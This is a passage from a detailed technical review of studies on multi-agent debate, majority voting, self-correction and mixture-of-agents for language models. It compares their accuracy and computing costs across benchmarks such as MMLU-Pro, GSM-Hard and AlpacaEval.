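| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | wrong | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | wrong | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | right | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | right | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | right | 94.2% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6. An immediate vote is right in the last three rows, which together have a probability of 68.3%. A vote is right 66.7% of the time after one round of discussion and 66.2% after two. One round changes the result from wrong to right on 14.1% of all questions, but from right to wrong on 15.6%.

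The vote loses accuracy even though the average copy does not. After the exchange, all five copies have the same shifted belief, so their next answers tend to be right or wrong together, which makes voting less useful. The theorem applies only to the average copy. It assumes that the copies are identical and that each receives the answers of all the others, and Choi and colleagues show that its condition can fail when the copies are connected in a ring.

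### Whether an argument counts for more than a vote

The most disputable premise is that each copy only counts the answers and ignores the arguments for them. Under this premise, a careful derivation and a careless mistake each add one to the weight of the answer they support. But the case for debate is that valid arguments persuade more often than invalid ones.

If each right answer in the example added two to its weight because it came with a better argument, and each wrong answer still added one, a vote after one round would be right 78.7% of the time instead of 66.7%. The theorem therefore shows that debate among copies is useless if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones, but experiments are needed to find out whether they can.

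Choi and colleagues checked the prediction by tracking the average accuracy of the five copies. Qwen's accuracy on medicine was 80.2% after both the first and fifth rounds, and on HellaSwag it went from 79.0% to 78.7%. Both are close to the accuracy of single answers, as predicted. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose slightly, from 81.5% for single answers to 83.4% after five rounds. The published curves look flat partly because they start after the first exchange, which leaves out the large drop on the sums. On formal logic, accuracy fell from 49.4% after one round to 40.5% after five. The largest departures from the prediction were therefore drops in accuracy.

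Choi and colleagues then changed the rules to favour correct answers. In one version, a copy keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, a copy has a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. Either change raised Qwen's average in two-round open debate from 73.3% to about 76.3%, with much of the gain on the sums. Both versions still scored below the immediate vote's 76.9%, which is unsurprising because they improve debate by keeping it closer to that initial vote.

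A third version did beat the vote, reaching 82.9% after five rounds of open debate. This version stops a copy from changing its answer once it is correct and lets the others keep trying, so it needs the answer key. Repeated guessing would also raise the score under that rule, so the result is weak evidence of persuasion.

### Copies that revised without reading one another

A debate gives each copy both the other copies' answers and another attempt at the question. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) separated the effects of the two. Ten copies of a small model answered a question and then revised their answers twice. In the debate, each copy read the reasoning of the other nine. In a self-correction condition, each copy saw only its own earlier answer. In a placebo condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems. All three conditions ended with a vote.

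The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, and the tests were GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard, the difficult word problems and multiple-choice questions from the study of thirty copies. The table gives accuracy in per cent after the last revision, both for the average copy and for the vote:

| Model and test | Average copy, debate | Average copy, self-correction | Vote, debate | Vote, self-correction | Vote, placebo |
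|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1 | 54.0 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4 | 37.3 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9 | 32.2 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 59.9 | 62.2 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 59.0 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8 | 42.4 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, and the irrelevant text beat it in five. If the copies had learned much from one another's arguments, relevant reasoning should have helped more than reasoning about some other problem. (The irrelevant text was still coherent mathematics, so it may have given the copies a useful example of how to set out a calculation.)

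In the first row, a single Qwen answer was right 25.6% of the time on GSM-Hard and debate reached 58.8%, but copies that never saw one another did slightly better. Most of the gain came from trying again, perhaps because the first instruction had limited answers to four lines. Without these controls, the group would have seemed to reason its way to answers that no member had found, because at least one of the ten copies was right on only 39.7% of the questions before the debate.

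In three of the six comparisons, the average copy was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the vote was less accurate. For Llama on GSM-Hard, the vote beat the average copy by 8.8 points after self-correction but by only 2.4 after debate. Reading each other's responses made the copies more alike, which removed most of the potential gain from voting. Bertalanič and Fortuna's measure of agreement for Qwen on MMLU-Hard was 90.1% after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction.

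How often copies changed their answers on MMLU-Hard also fits the martingale model. Qwen copies changed a right answer to a wrong one 12.9% of the time and a wrong answer to a right one 18.9% of the time, which Bertalanič and Fortuna describe as a constructive exchange. But the first rate applies to more copies, because about 60% were right before the exchange. The losses therefore come to 7.7% of all copies and the gains to 7.6%. For Llama, the losses were about 9.4% and the gains 8.9%.

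Qwen's scores on MMLU-Hard, 66.7% with self-correction and 60.7% with debate, are less certain than the reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests. The test treats 300 results as independent, but they come from 100 questions run three times. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, and self-correction scored 68%, 64% and 68%, so much of the gap comes from one poor debate run. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the sampling randomness from 0.4 to 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and self-correction 60.0%. Qwen's GSM-Hard results are more certain because they cover 1,017 questions and the runs differed by little more than a percentage point.

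The harm from debate is clearest with Ministral. On GSM-Hard, its copies abandoned a right answer 70% of the time after reading the other copies' responses. Across all three runs, self-correction solved 100 problems that debate did not. A vote before the debate would have solved 56 of them, because a majority of the copies already had the right answer.

On MMLU-Hard, however, most of Ministral's apparent loss came from the limit of 350 tokens per response. Under that limit, debate scored 40.7% and self-correction 67.0%, but 82% of the debaters' final responses were cut off before they reached an answer. When the researchers raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank from 26 points to 3. Cut-off responses may also have affected Qwen's sums in the five-copy experiment.

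Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the losses on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever they are talking to. Their evidence is that Qwen copies adopted their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. But agreement before the debate was already 87.2%, so many copies would have given that answer anyway. The comparison with self-correction is better evidence that reading the others increased conformity. Qwen scored 60.7% whether each copy read two others or all nine, so reading two was enough to lose the advantage of working alone.

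### Adding members, adding rounds and deciding when to stop

In the open and sparse debates among five copies, the average score fell with every increase in the number of rounds. Kaesberg and colleagues had also found that scores on StrategyQA drifted slightly down as they added rounds, but slightly up as they added members, and they recommend adding members. This seems sensible for copies under the martingale model, because a new copy adds a fresh draw, while a new round only shares the existing draws among the copies.

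Two of their other experiments suggest that the copies do better when they work independently for longer. By default, one copy of Llama 3 8B wrote a draft and the next ones responded to it, often doing little more than agreeing. When every copy had to write its own draft first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 3.3 points on average. When the copies also stopped exchanging messages and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round, it rose by 7.4 points.

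In the reverse test, members shared their reasoning but not their final answers, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. It should have worked well if arguments helped more than votes. This is only modest evidence that small models gain little from one another's arguments, because the restriction may have made the messages worse in other ways.

The rule for ending a discussion matters too. Kaesberg and colleagues compared voting after at least three rounds with consensus, where members speak in turn and stop once enough of them agree. Their summary is that voting suits reasoning tasks, with a lead of 13.2 points, and consensus suits knowledge tasks, with a lead of 2.8. The averages for each test, with Llama 3 in two sizes, are less tidy:

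| Test | 8B, vote | 8B, consensus | 70B, vote | 70B, consensus | 70B, one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
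| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

Two tests account for nearly all of the 13.2-point gap. On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, the 8B model often failed to follow the instructions under consensus, and the gap disappeared with the 70B model. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where some questions have no answer in the text, the gap remained. Consensus did better on the unanswerable questions and worse on the answerable ones, so the groups may have differed mainly in how readily they declared a question unanswerable. Voting also involved more discussion, averaging 3.4 rounds compared with 1.4 for consensus.

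The last column shows the 70B model's scores when it gave a single answer after being told to reason step by step. These scores beat the average for voting on four of the six tests and the average for consensus on five. With this larger model, using a discussion instead of a single answer lowered scores more than choosing the worse of the two decision methods did.

### Sixteen wins in 180 comparisons

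A single step-by-step answer was also the baseline for Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* They tested five published debate methods with four models from 2024 (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 in its 8B and 70B sizes) on nine tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Most methods used about six calls per question. Over the 36 combinations of model and test, the results were:

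| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Mind (Du and colleagues' debate) | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| Multi-Persona (two opposed debaters and a judge) | 0 | 8 | 28 |
| Exchange-of-Thought (three roles, stated confidence) | 2 | 13 | 21 |
| ChatEval (assigned roles, then a vote) | 4 | 22 | 10 |
| AgentVerse (roles chosen for each task, and a judge) | 5 | 14 | 17 |

Debate won 16 of the 180 comparisons, tied 73 and lost 91. A tie means that three runs of each method did not differ significantly, which is only weak evidence that the methods were equally good. If every method were exactly as good as the baseline, chance would still produce about four or five wins, so at least some of the 16 are probably real.

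The baseline had the advantage of being told to reason step by step, which the instructions for Society of Mind and ChatEval did not explicitly ask for. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it answered directly, 74.7% in a Society of Mind debate and 80.7% with the step-by-step instruction alone. Debate helped, but less than the instruction did. Zhang and colleagues found that the same instruction also improved debates, so some of the 91 losses reflect the wording of the prompt.

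Self-consistency was harder to beat. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored highest of all the methods on five of the seven tests where a vote is possible. Increasing the debates from two to four rounds, or from three to nine members, left most results about the same. The main exception was Exchange-of-Thought, whose score on GSM8K rose above that of the single answer as it gained members.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that mixing models would improve debate. When they drew each Society of Mind response at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the average over the nine tests was 76.7%, compared with 74.3% for debates among copies of GPT-4o-mini and 69.9% for debates among copies of Llama. The mixed debate also beat the 72.5% mean of the two models' step-by-step answers, but GPT-4o-mini's own step-by-step answers did slightly better, averaging 77.0%.

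### A debate designed to bring out missing evidence

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that the rules of most debates reward the wrong behaviour. Debaters gain by misleading the judge when they must defend opposite sides, and by dropping their objections when they must agree. In the paper's analysis, messages help a judge only if they carry information about the right answer that the judge does not already have. The martingale model rules out such information because it treats every argument as one more vote.

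In their own protocol, two models debate only when their first answers differ. Each debater is asked to supply evidence the other has missed, quote its sources exactly and point out weaknesses in its own case. A judge then decides. The main task was to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses. The debaters were two different models, so the experiment does not test debate between copies of one model.

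GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B were about equally good at this task, and the better of the two scored 81.0 alone. Their cooperative debate scored 83.5, averaged over ten runs, while a debate that sought consensus scored 82.1 and one between opposed sides scored 62.1. With Llama instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the cooperative debate scored 83.1. Depending on the instructions, the pair therefore scored from about two points above the better model alone to about nineteen below it.

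These are F2 scores, not accuracies. F2 combines precision P (the share of flagged responses that really contain a mistake) and recall R (the share of faulty responses that the judge flags) as 5PR / (4P + R), which gives recall much more weight than precision. If 60% of the responses were faulty, a judge that flagged every response would score 88. In a separate single run on mathematics problems, the published scores imply that the cooperative debate caught every faulty response, but that more than a third of its flags were false alarms. Some of the gain may therefore come from flagging responses more readily.

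The advantage did not extend to ordinary mathematics. On GSM8K, a cooperative debate between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.0% to 90.6%, depending on the number of calls, and Qwen alone scored 90.4% to 91.4%. With 16 calls on AIME 2024, the debate solved six of the 30 problems and Qwen alone solved four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

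## Groups and single models given the same computing budget

In Choi and colleagues' study, the debates did worse than votes that used less computing, so an equal budget would not have helped debate. Budgets matter more when a group wins, because extra computing could explain the win. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 try to hold computing equal, and their results are still mixed.

### How many samples a debate costs

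Suppose a question is 200 tokens long and every answer 300. Three members debate for three rounds, and each keeps the whole transcript in view. In the first round a member reads 200 tokens. In the second it reads 1,100 (the question, its own answer and the two others), and in the third 2,000. Over nine calls the members write 2,700 tokens and read 9,900. An independent sample needs one call, 300 written tokens and 200 read ones. The number of samples a vote may use at equal cost depends on what counts as cost:

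| Budget held equal | Samples for the vote |
|---|---|
| Calls | 9 |
| Tokens written | 9 |
| Estimated running time | 11 |
| All tokens read and written | 25 |

Wunderlich and colleagues' formula gives the running time. A model reads a prompt in one pass but reloads its weights from memory for every token it writes. On the hardware they assume, writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, so rereading the transcript adds little time.

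Whether debate beats voting can depend on how the budget is measured. If every question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right 60% of the time, a vote of nine samples scores 73%, a vote of eleven scores 75% and a vote of 25 scores 85%. A debate that scores 78% would therefore win by the first three measures and lose by the fourth.

A budget of reasoning tokens doesn't count the text that debaters read. Elapsed time depends on the hardware, because a server can run many samples in parallel, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one.

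Measured computing use differs just as much. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debates of this shape with nine samples. The debaters wrote 1.06 times as many tokens, took 1.61 times as long and used 3.42 times as many tokens in total. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, capped both a vote of three and a seven-call debate at 960 written tokens per question. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a median of 26 tokens for the vote and 518 for the debate. Despite the shared cap, the debate used 2.3 times as many calls and 20 times as many written tokens, and cost about 2.4 times as much money.

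### Debate against a vote

Wunderlich and colleagues found debate slightly more accurate than voting at equal estimated running time. They tested copies of Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with computing budgets up to about 20 times that of a single answer. The single answer scored 64.3%, the best vote 68.7% (ten samples) and the best debate 70.0% (four members, two rounds).

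The 1.3-point lead amounts to 13 questions. If the two methods differed on 15% of the questions, the margin of error on the gap would be about 2.4 points. Wunderlich and colleagues also chose each method's best setting using the same questions on which they report its score. Debate had more chances of a lucky high score because it has two settings to vary, the number of members and the number of rounds, while voting has only the number of samples.

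Ferreira and colleagues found no such lead. They tested 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, from Mistral 7B to the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Three copies debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine samples. Each model answered 100 questions per test, and the average scores in per cent were:

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
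| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |

Debate scored three to seven points higher than a single answer on every test except arithmetic, where most models were already near 100%. It did no better than voting, and was significantly worse on CommonsenseQA.

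Discussion seemed to help mixed groups more than groups made of copies of one model. Mixed groups overturned a wrong first-round majority 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for copies. Yet 80 mixed groups of three averaged 88.4% accuracy after debating, while voting over nine samples, three from each of the same models, averaged 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. The overturn rate excludes cases where discussion reversed a correct majority, and the nine-sample vote can also correct a wrong majority among the first three answers.

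Mixing models helped some weak groups. In 19 combinations of group and test, a mixed group scored at least ten points higher after debate than its best member. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting.

The clearest claim for debate comes from *MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025), which tested GPT-4o on online shopping products. The model had to infer attributes of 1,610 products, such as a garment's neckline, from a picture and a title. A single answer was right 85.68% of the time, a vote over ten answers 86.69%, and a five-round debate between two copies, which also took ten calls, 87.91%.

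Most of that lead disappears in the paper's breakdown by number of rounds, which gives the same five-round debate 86.83%, about two products more than the vote. (The breakdown's scores for each product category imply 87.2%, so 86.83% may be a misprint.) The higher figure behind that lead is exactly what results from picking the best number of rounds for each category, which requires the answer key: two for footwear, jewellery and food, three for home goods and five for clothing.

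Debate among five copies over two rounds used ten calls and scored 86.15%, below the ten-call vote. Debate between two copies over two rounds did better, scoring 87.42% with only four calls. That is about 12 more products correct than the vote, a difference that could still be due to chance.

### Limits that handicap one side

Budgets that are nominally equal can differ in practice. Ferreira and colleagues found two such errors in their own experiments. The first concerned the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The debate transcript filled the windows of five models that reason at length, and they returned empty final answers, which counted as wrong. Across four tests, debate seemed to trail voting by 1.84 points, but rerunning with a larger window reduced the gap to 0.06 points.

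The second error favoured debate. On GPQA Diamond, eight reasoning models had a limit of 4,096 tokens per response when they should have had 40,960. Independent samples hit the limit in the middle of a derivation, while debaters could build on answers others had already reached. Debate led by 3.2 points before the correction and trailed by 0.6 after it, and neither gap was significant. After the correction, the debaters typically wrote only 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine samples. A vote with as many written tokens as the debate would have had five or six samples, and debate might have beaten it.

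Hu and colleagues' cap left only 192 tokens for each debater's first answer. This put debate at a disadvantage on GSM8K, where solutions need space, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with a vote. On MuSiQue, whose questions require connecting facts from several passages, Llama scored 43.7% with debate, 40.3% with a vote and 39.7% with a single answer. But the median single answer was nine tokens long, so debate beat answers with hardly any written reasoning, even though the cap would have allowed plenty. With Ministral 3 8B, the vote beat debate by two points on the same questions.

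### One chain of reasoning or a divided budget

A single model can also spend the whole budget on one long chain of reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared this with five group designs that divided the same number of reasoning tokens among their members. They used four models from 2025 (Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and two tests, FRAMES and the hardest MuSiQue questions. The averages over models and tests, in per cent, were:

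| Cap on reasoning tokens | One model | Steps in sequence | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The groups' lead at 100 tokens is partly due to unequal token use. The lead is largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where the sequential group scored 65.4% and the single model 36.8%. Google's service does not strictly enforce the cap, and by Google's count the group used 281 tokens and the single model 84.

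At the highest cap, the models stopped long before they reached it. On FRAMES, DeepSeek's model alone scored about the same as selection (45.6% versus 45.8%) with less than a third as many reasoning tokens (an average of 960 versus 3,163).

Debate did beat the single model with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. At a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single model scored 41.9%, or 45.5% when its prompt asked it to weigh several interpretations first. However, by Google's count, debate used about three times as many reasoning tokens as the single model without that instruction, and about twice as many as the single model with it. Those counts are also unreliable, since in one setting Google reported 1,687 tokens for reasoning text that was about 359 tokens long.

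Tran and Kiela's debate was also a weak version of the protocol. They instructed the debaters to output only a final answer, so each critic saw its opponent's answer without the argument for it. None of the five designs was a plain vote.

To explain the result, Tran and Kiela use a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single model's context, and M the messages that members write on the basis of C. Then

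I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal reader of C can therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of M. But language models are not ideal readers. The same inequality holds for repeated samples, which contain no information about the answer beyond what the model and the question already supply, and yet a vote over them often raises accuracy.

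In theory, a group can beat a single model when the model uses its context badly. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the reasoning text of Qwen3-30B-A3B before it gave its answer. With 30% of the tokens replaced by random ones, the single model scored 24.3% and the sequential group 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the single model scored 20.0% and the group 22.5%. Masking 70% of the words gave the group a smaller lead, and deleting words or adding irrelevant sentences gave it none at the heaviest setting. The corruption affected each member's reasoning but not the messages between members, which may explain the group's advantage. This kind of corruption is very different from the ordinary difficulty of reading a long document.

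A newer model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, also did no better as a group. Without a cap, it scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential group.

### Blending and larger models

Wunderlich and colleagues got their best result from blending. Five copies of Llama 3.1 70B wrote and rewrote drafts over three layers, and a final call produced the answer, for a total of 16 calls. Blending scored 71.4%, which was 2.7 points above the best vote and slightly outside the margin estimated for debate. They recommend voting for budgets of up to three times the computing needed for a single answer. Blending already achieved most of its gain at about five times that amount.

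The extra computing appeared to help most on hard questions. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted the questions by how often 20 single answers were right. Averaged over all methods, accuracy on questions with a success rate below 25% rose from 8.4% to 17.4% at the largest budgets. Voting alone should do little for such questions, so debate and blending may have recovered some correct answers that only a minority gave. But if the 8.4% comes from the same 20 answers used for sorting, some questions looked hard only because of bad luck and would improve on any new attempt. More than half of the gain had already appeared at one to five times the computing used for a single answer.

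Blending depended more on the model that wrote the drafts than on the model that wrote the final answer. When the 8B version of Llama 3.1 wrote the drafts and the 70B version wrote the final answer, blending scored 52.9%, about 11 points below a single answer from the 70B model. With the roles reversed, it scored 69.6%. No protocol raised the 8B model's score to 53%, so the larger model was the better use of the computing budget.

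Fact-checking produced the opposite result. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 models from 2026 the same evidence for each of 300 claims. A model could judge a claim supported or refuted, or judge the evidence conflicting or insufficient. In the group with roles, two members proposed quoted findings, a third checked them, and a program derived the verdict or abstained.

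| System | Right verdicts | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B model, one reading | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| 27B model, one reading | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
| 9B model, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| 9B model, group with roles | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |

The vote beat the group with roles by 32 claims while using a similar number of tokens. The group abstained on 132 claims, and a single reading had been right on 63 of those. When the group decided, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the single reading. Using the group's verdict where it reached one, and the single reading elsewhere, gave 195 right verdicts, almost the same as the vote.

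The 27B model lost for a similar reason. It answered "not enough evidence" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that only 45 deserved that verdict. Its definite verdicts were right slightly more often than the 9B model's, so it would have done better on a set with more undecidable claims. The two models used almost the same number of tokens, but the larger one took 2.7 times as long, so token count is a poor measure of computing budget when comparing models of different sizes.

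### Sending only some questions to debate

If different protocols solve different questions, a user could run the one that takes the most compute only on the questions that need it. Hu and colleagues' Llama model would have scored 57.7% on MuSiQue, 14 points above debate alone, with a perfect choice for each question among a single answer, a vote and a debate. Part of that gap is luck, because three random attempts with the same protocol would also succeed on different questions.

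Their practical rule starts a debate only when all three votes differ. It scored 45.0% with Llama and 50.7% with Ministral, or 1.3 and 1.7 points above the best single protocol, and both gains could be chance. For Llama, debate changed the vote's result as follows:

| First three answers | Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 |
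| All differ | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three answers differed, the vote was right on only about 12 questions, so debate had few correct answers to overturn. It overturned two of them, compared with 18 of 66 when the answers agreed. Hu and colleagues conclude that debate is safe when the answers disagree, but two cases are too few to establish a lower rate.

The rule also misses most of the questions that debate could fix. Of the 47 wrong votes that debate corrected, 31 (66%) had at least two matching answers. The paper's abstract calls these 31 unanimous, but only 17 were (36% of the 47). Hu and colleagues tried to find such cases by asking Llama to give one reason its unanimous answer might be wrong and to say whether it would change the answer. Llama changed its answer all 127 times, whether the original was right or wrong.

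### What could explain the disagreement

Wunderlich and colleagues found debate ahead of a vote, and Ferreira and colleagues did not. Both used MMLU-Pro, so the strength of the group members explains the difference better than the choice of test does. Nine of Ferreira and colleagues' models scored below 55% alone on that test, and they averaged 41.1% with debate and 46.6% with the vote. The other 14 averaged 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with the vote. For models about as capable as Llama 3.1 70B, the two studies' results therefore differ by only about a point, which could be due to chance. The pattern was similar in mixed groups, where debate scored 0.4 points higher than the vote when all three members were strong and 2.9 points lower when one was middling and two were weak.

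The budget measure probably doesn't explain the difference between these two studies either. Wunderlich and colleagues' formula gives little weight to the tokens that models read, but their vote had levelled off at around ten samples, so a larger budget would have helped it little. In Ferreira and colleagues' comparison, counting all tokens would have given the vote more samples, but it had already tied or won. The measure matters more for Hu and colleagues' MuSiQue result and for the Gemini debates, where the groups used far more tokens under the same cap.

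Ferreira and colleagues varied the makeup of groups and found that mixing different models did not give debate a general advantage over a vote. Debate had a significant lead in only one of the 20 combinations of group type and test, by 2.8 points on MMLU in groups of five drawn from four models. Giving copies of a model different personalities hurt results. On CommonsenseQA, debate's score fell from 78.3% to 73.9%. In the fact-checking study, replacing the 27B checker with Google's Gemma 4 31B raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 164, a difference that could be due to chance.

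The baselines differ as well. Five of the studies included a vote, but Tran and Kiela compared groups with one chain of reasoning. They found that one model is enough, but we can't tell from this whether several short chains would beat one long one. Only Wunderlich and colleagues compared layered blending with a vote on the same computing budget, and they used a single family of models that did not reason at length before answering.

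## Combining drafts from different models: choosing one or blending them

Wunderlich and colleagues got their best result on an equal budget by blending drafts from copies of one model. They used mixture-of-agents, a method originally meant to combine different models. Wang, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) after finding that models wrote better answers when they first read other models' answers, even answers worse than their own.

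### Six models in three layers

Their main group had six open models from early 2024: Qwen1.5 in two sizes (72B and 110B), WizardLM-2 8x22B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and DBRX. In the first layer, each model drafted an answer. In the second, each model read all six drafts and was told to combine them into one better answer, with a warning that some might be biased or wrong. Qwen1.5-110B then wrote the final answer from the six new drafts, so each question took 13 model calls.

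The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers to 805 user requests with those of an earlier GPT-4 model. After adjusting for answer length, the group's win rate was 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51.3% for the group's best member, WizardLM. Without the adjustment, WizardLM scored 62.3% and the group 59.8%, so the group's lead depends on adjusting for length.

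The score depended heavily on which model blended the drafts. In a two-layer version with the same six first drafts, it was 61.3% with Qwen1.5-110B as the blender, 52.9% with WizardLM and 41.5% with DBRX. WizardLM was a mediocre blender even though it wrote the best answers alone.

Wang and colleagues also compared drafts from six different models with six drafts from one model. They concluded that variety helps, because the mixed group scored 61.3% and the single-model group 56.7%. The single model was evidently Qwen1.5-110B, since another table in the paper gives the same 56.7% for that model's drafts. That table also gives 63.8% for drafts from WizardLM alone, which is higher than the mixed group's score.

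### Six drafts from the best model

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested Self-MoA, a method in which the best available model writes all the drafts and a blender combines them. With six WizardLM drafts and Qwen1.5-110B as the blender, Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for drafts from six different models. Both versions took seven model calls. The three-layer mixed group scored 65.4% with 13 calls.

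They also tried having Qwen1.5-110B return the answer most consistent with the other drafts instead of a blend:

| Drafts | Most consistent answer | Blending |
|---|---|---|
| Six different models | 53.8% | 59.1% |
| Six from WizardLM | 60.2% | 65.7% |

Using only WizardLM's drafts instead of the mixed group's added about 6.5 points under either protocol. Blending the drafts instead of choosing one added about 5.4 points with either set. A single answer from WizardLM, the group's best model, scored 53.1%, and choosing from the mixed group's drafts did barely better. The selection method picked the most consistent draft, which is not always the best one, so a judge looking for quality might have chosen better.

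Li and colleagues then mixed three small specialists from 2024: Qwen2-7B for general knowledge (MMLU), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite for predicting what short programs do (CRUX) and Qwen2-Math-7B for competition mathematics (MATH). They tried 13 combinations of six drafts, with Qwen2-7B as the blender. Accuracy in per cent was:

| Test | Specialist alone | Best of 13 mixtures | Blend of the specialist's drafts |
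|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| CRUX | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 |
| MATH | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 |

On the programming and mathematics tests, every mixture scored below the specialist alone. Part of the loss comes from the blender, which scored 36.3% and 53.8% on those two tests by itself. When the mathematics model blended its own drafts, it scored 69.8%, almost the same as with a single answer.

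### What variety is worth

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much quality a group can give up for more variety. They built about 70 sets of drafts for each test by changing the combination of models and the sampling randomness. Their measure of quality was the average accuracy of the six drafts. For variety they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct drafts a set contains. It is computed from a table of similarities between the drafts, divided by their number, as

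exp(−Σ λ ln λ),

where the λ are the table's eigenvalues. As in Bertalanič and Fortuna's count of varied answers, six identical drafts score 1 and six with nothing in common score 6.

They then fitted the blended answer's accuracy as a weighted sum of quality and variety, measuring both in standard deviations:

| Test | Gain from quality | Gain from variety | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
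| MMLU | 2.6 points | 1.8 points | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 points | 1.4 points | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 points | 2.8 points | 76% |

Quality and variety both help, but quality helps more. On CRUX, one standard deviation of extra variety improves the result only if quality falls by less than 0.31 standard deviations (1.4/4.5). On MMLU the limit is 0.72. These limits apply to three models of very unequal skill and would change with other models. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) uses the same trade-off to choose a team, scoring each candidate team on its members' average quality, how little their errors overlap and how differently they answer.

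Mixing drafts from different models beat using drafts from one model in two of Li and colleagues' experiments. When they averaged the three tests, as if the questions arrived in random order, two mixtures of the coding and mathematics models scored 60.0% and 59.9%. Six drafts from the coding model, the best single model overall, scored 59.7%. But sending each question to the model that specialises in it would have averaged 61.8%, with only one call per question. This is often practical, since it is usually easy to tell a mathematics problem from a piece of code.

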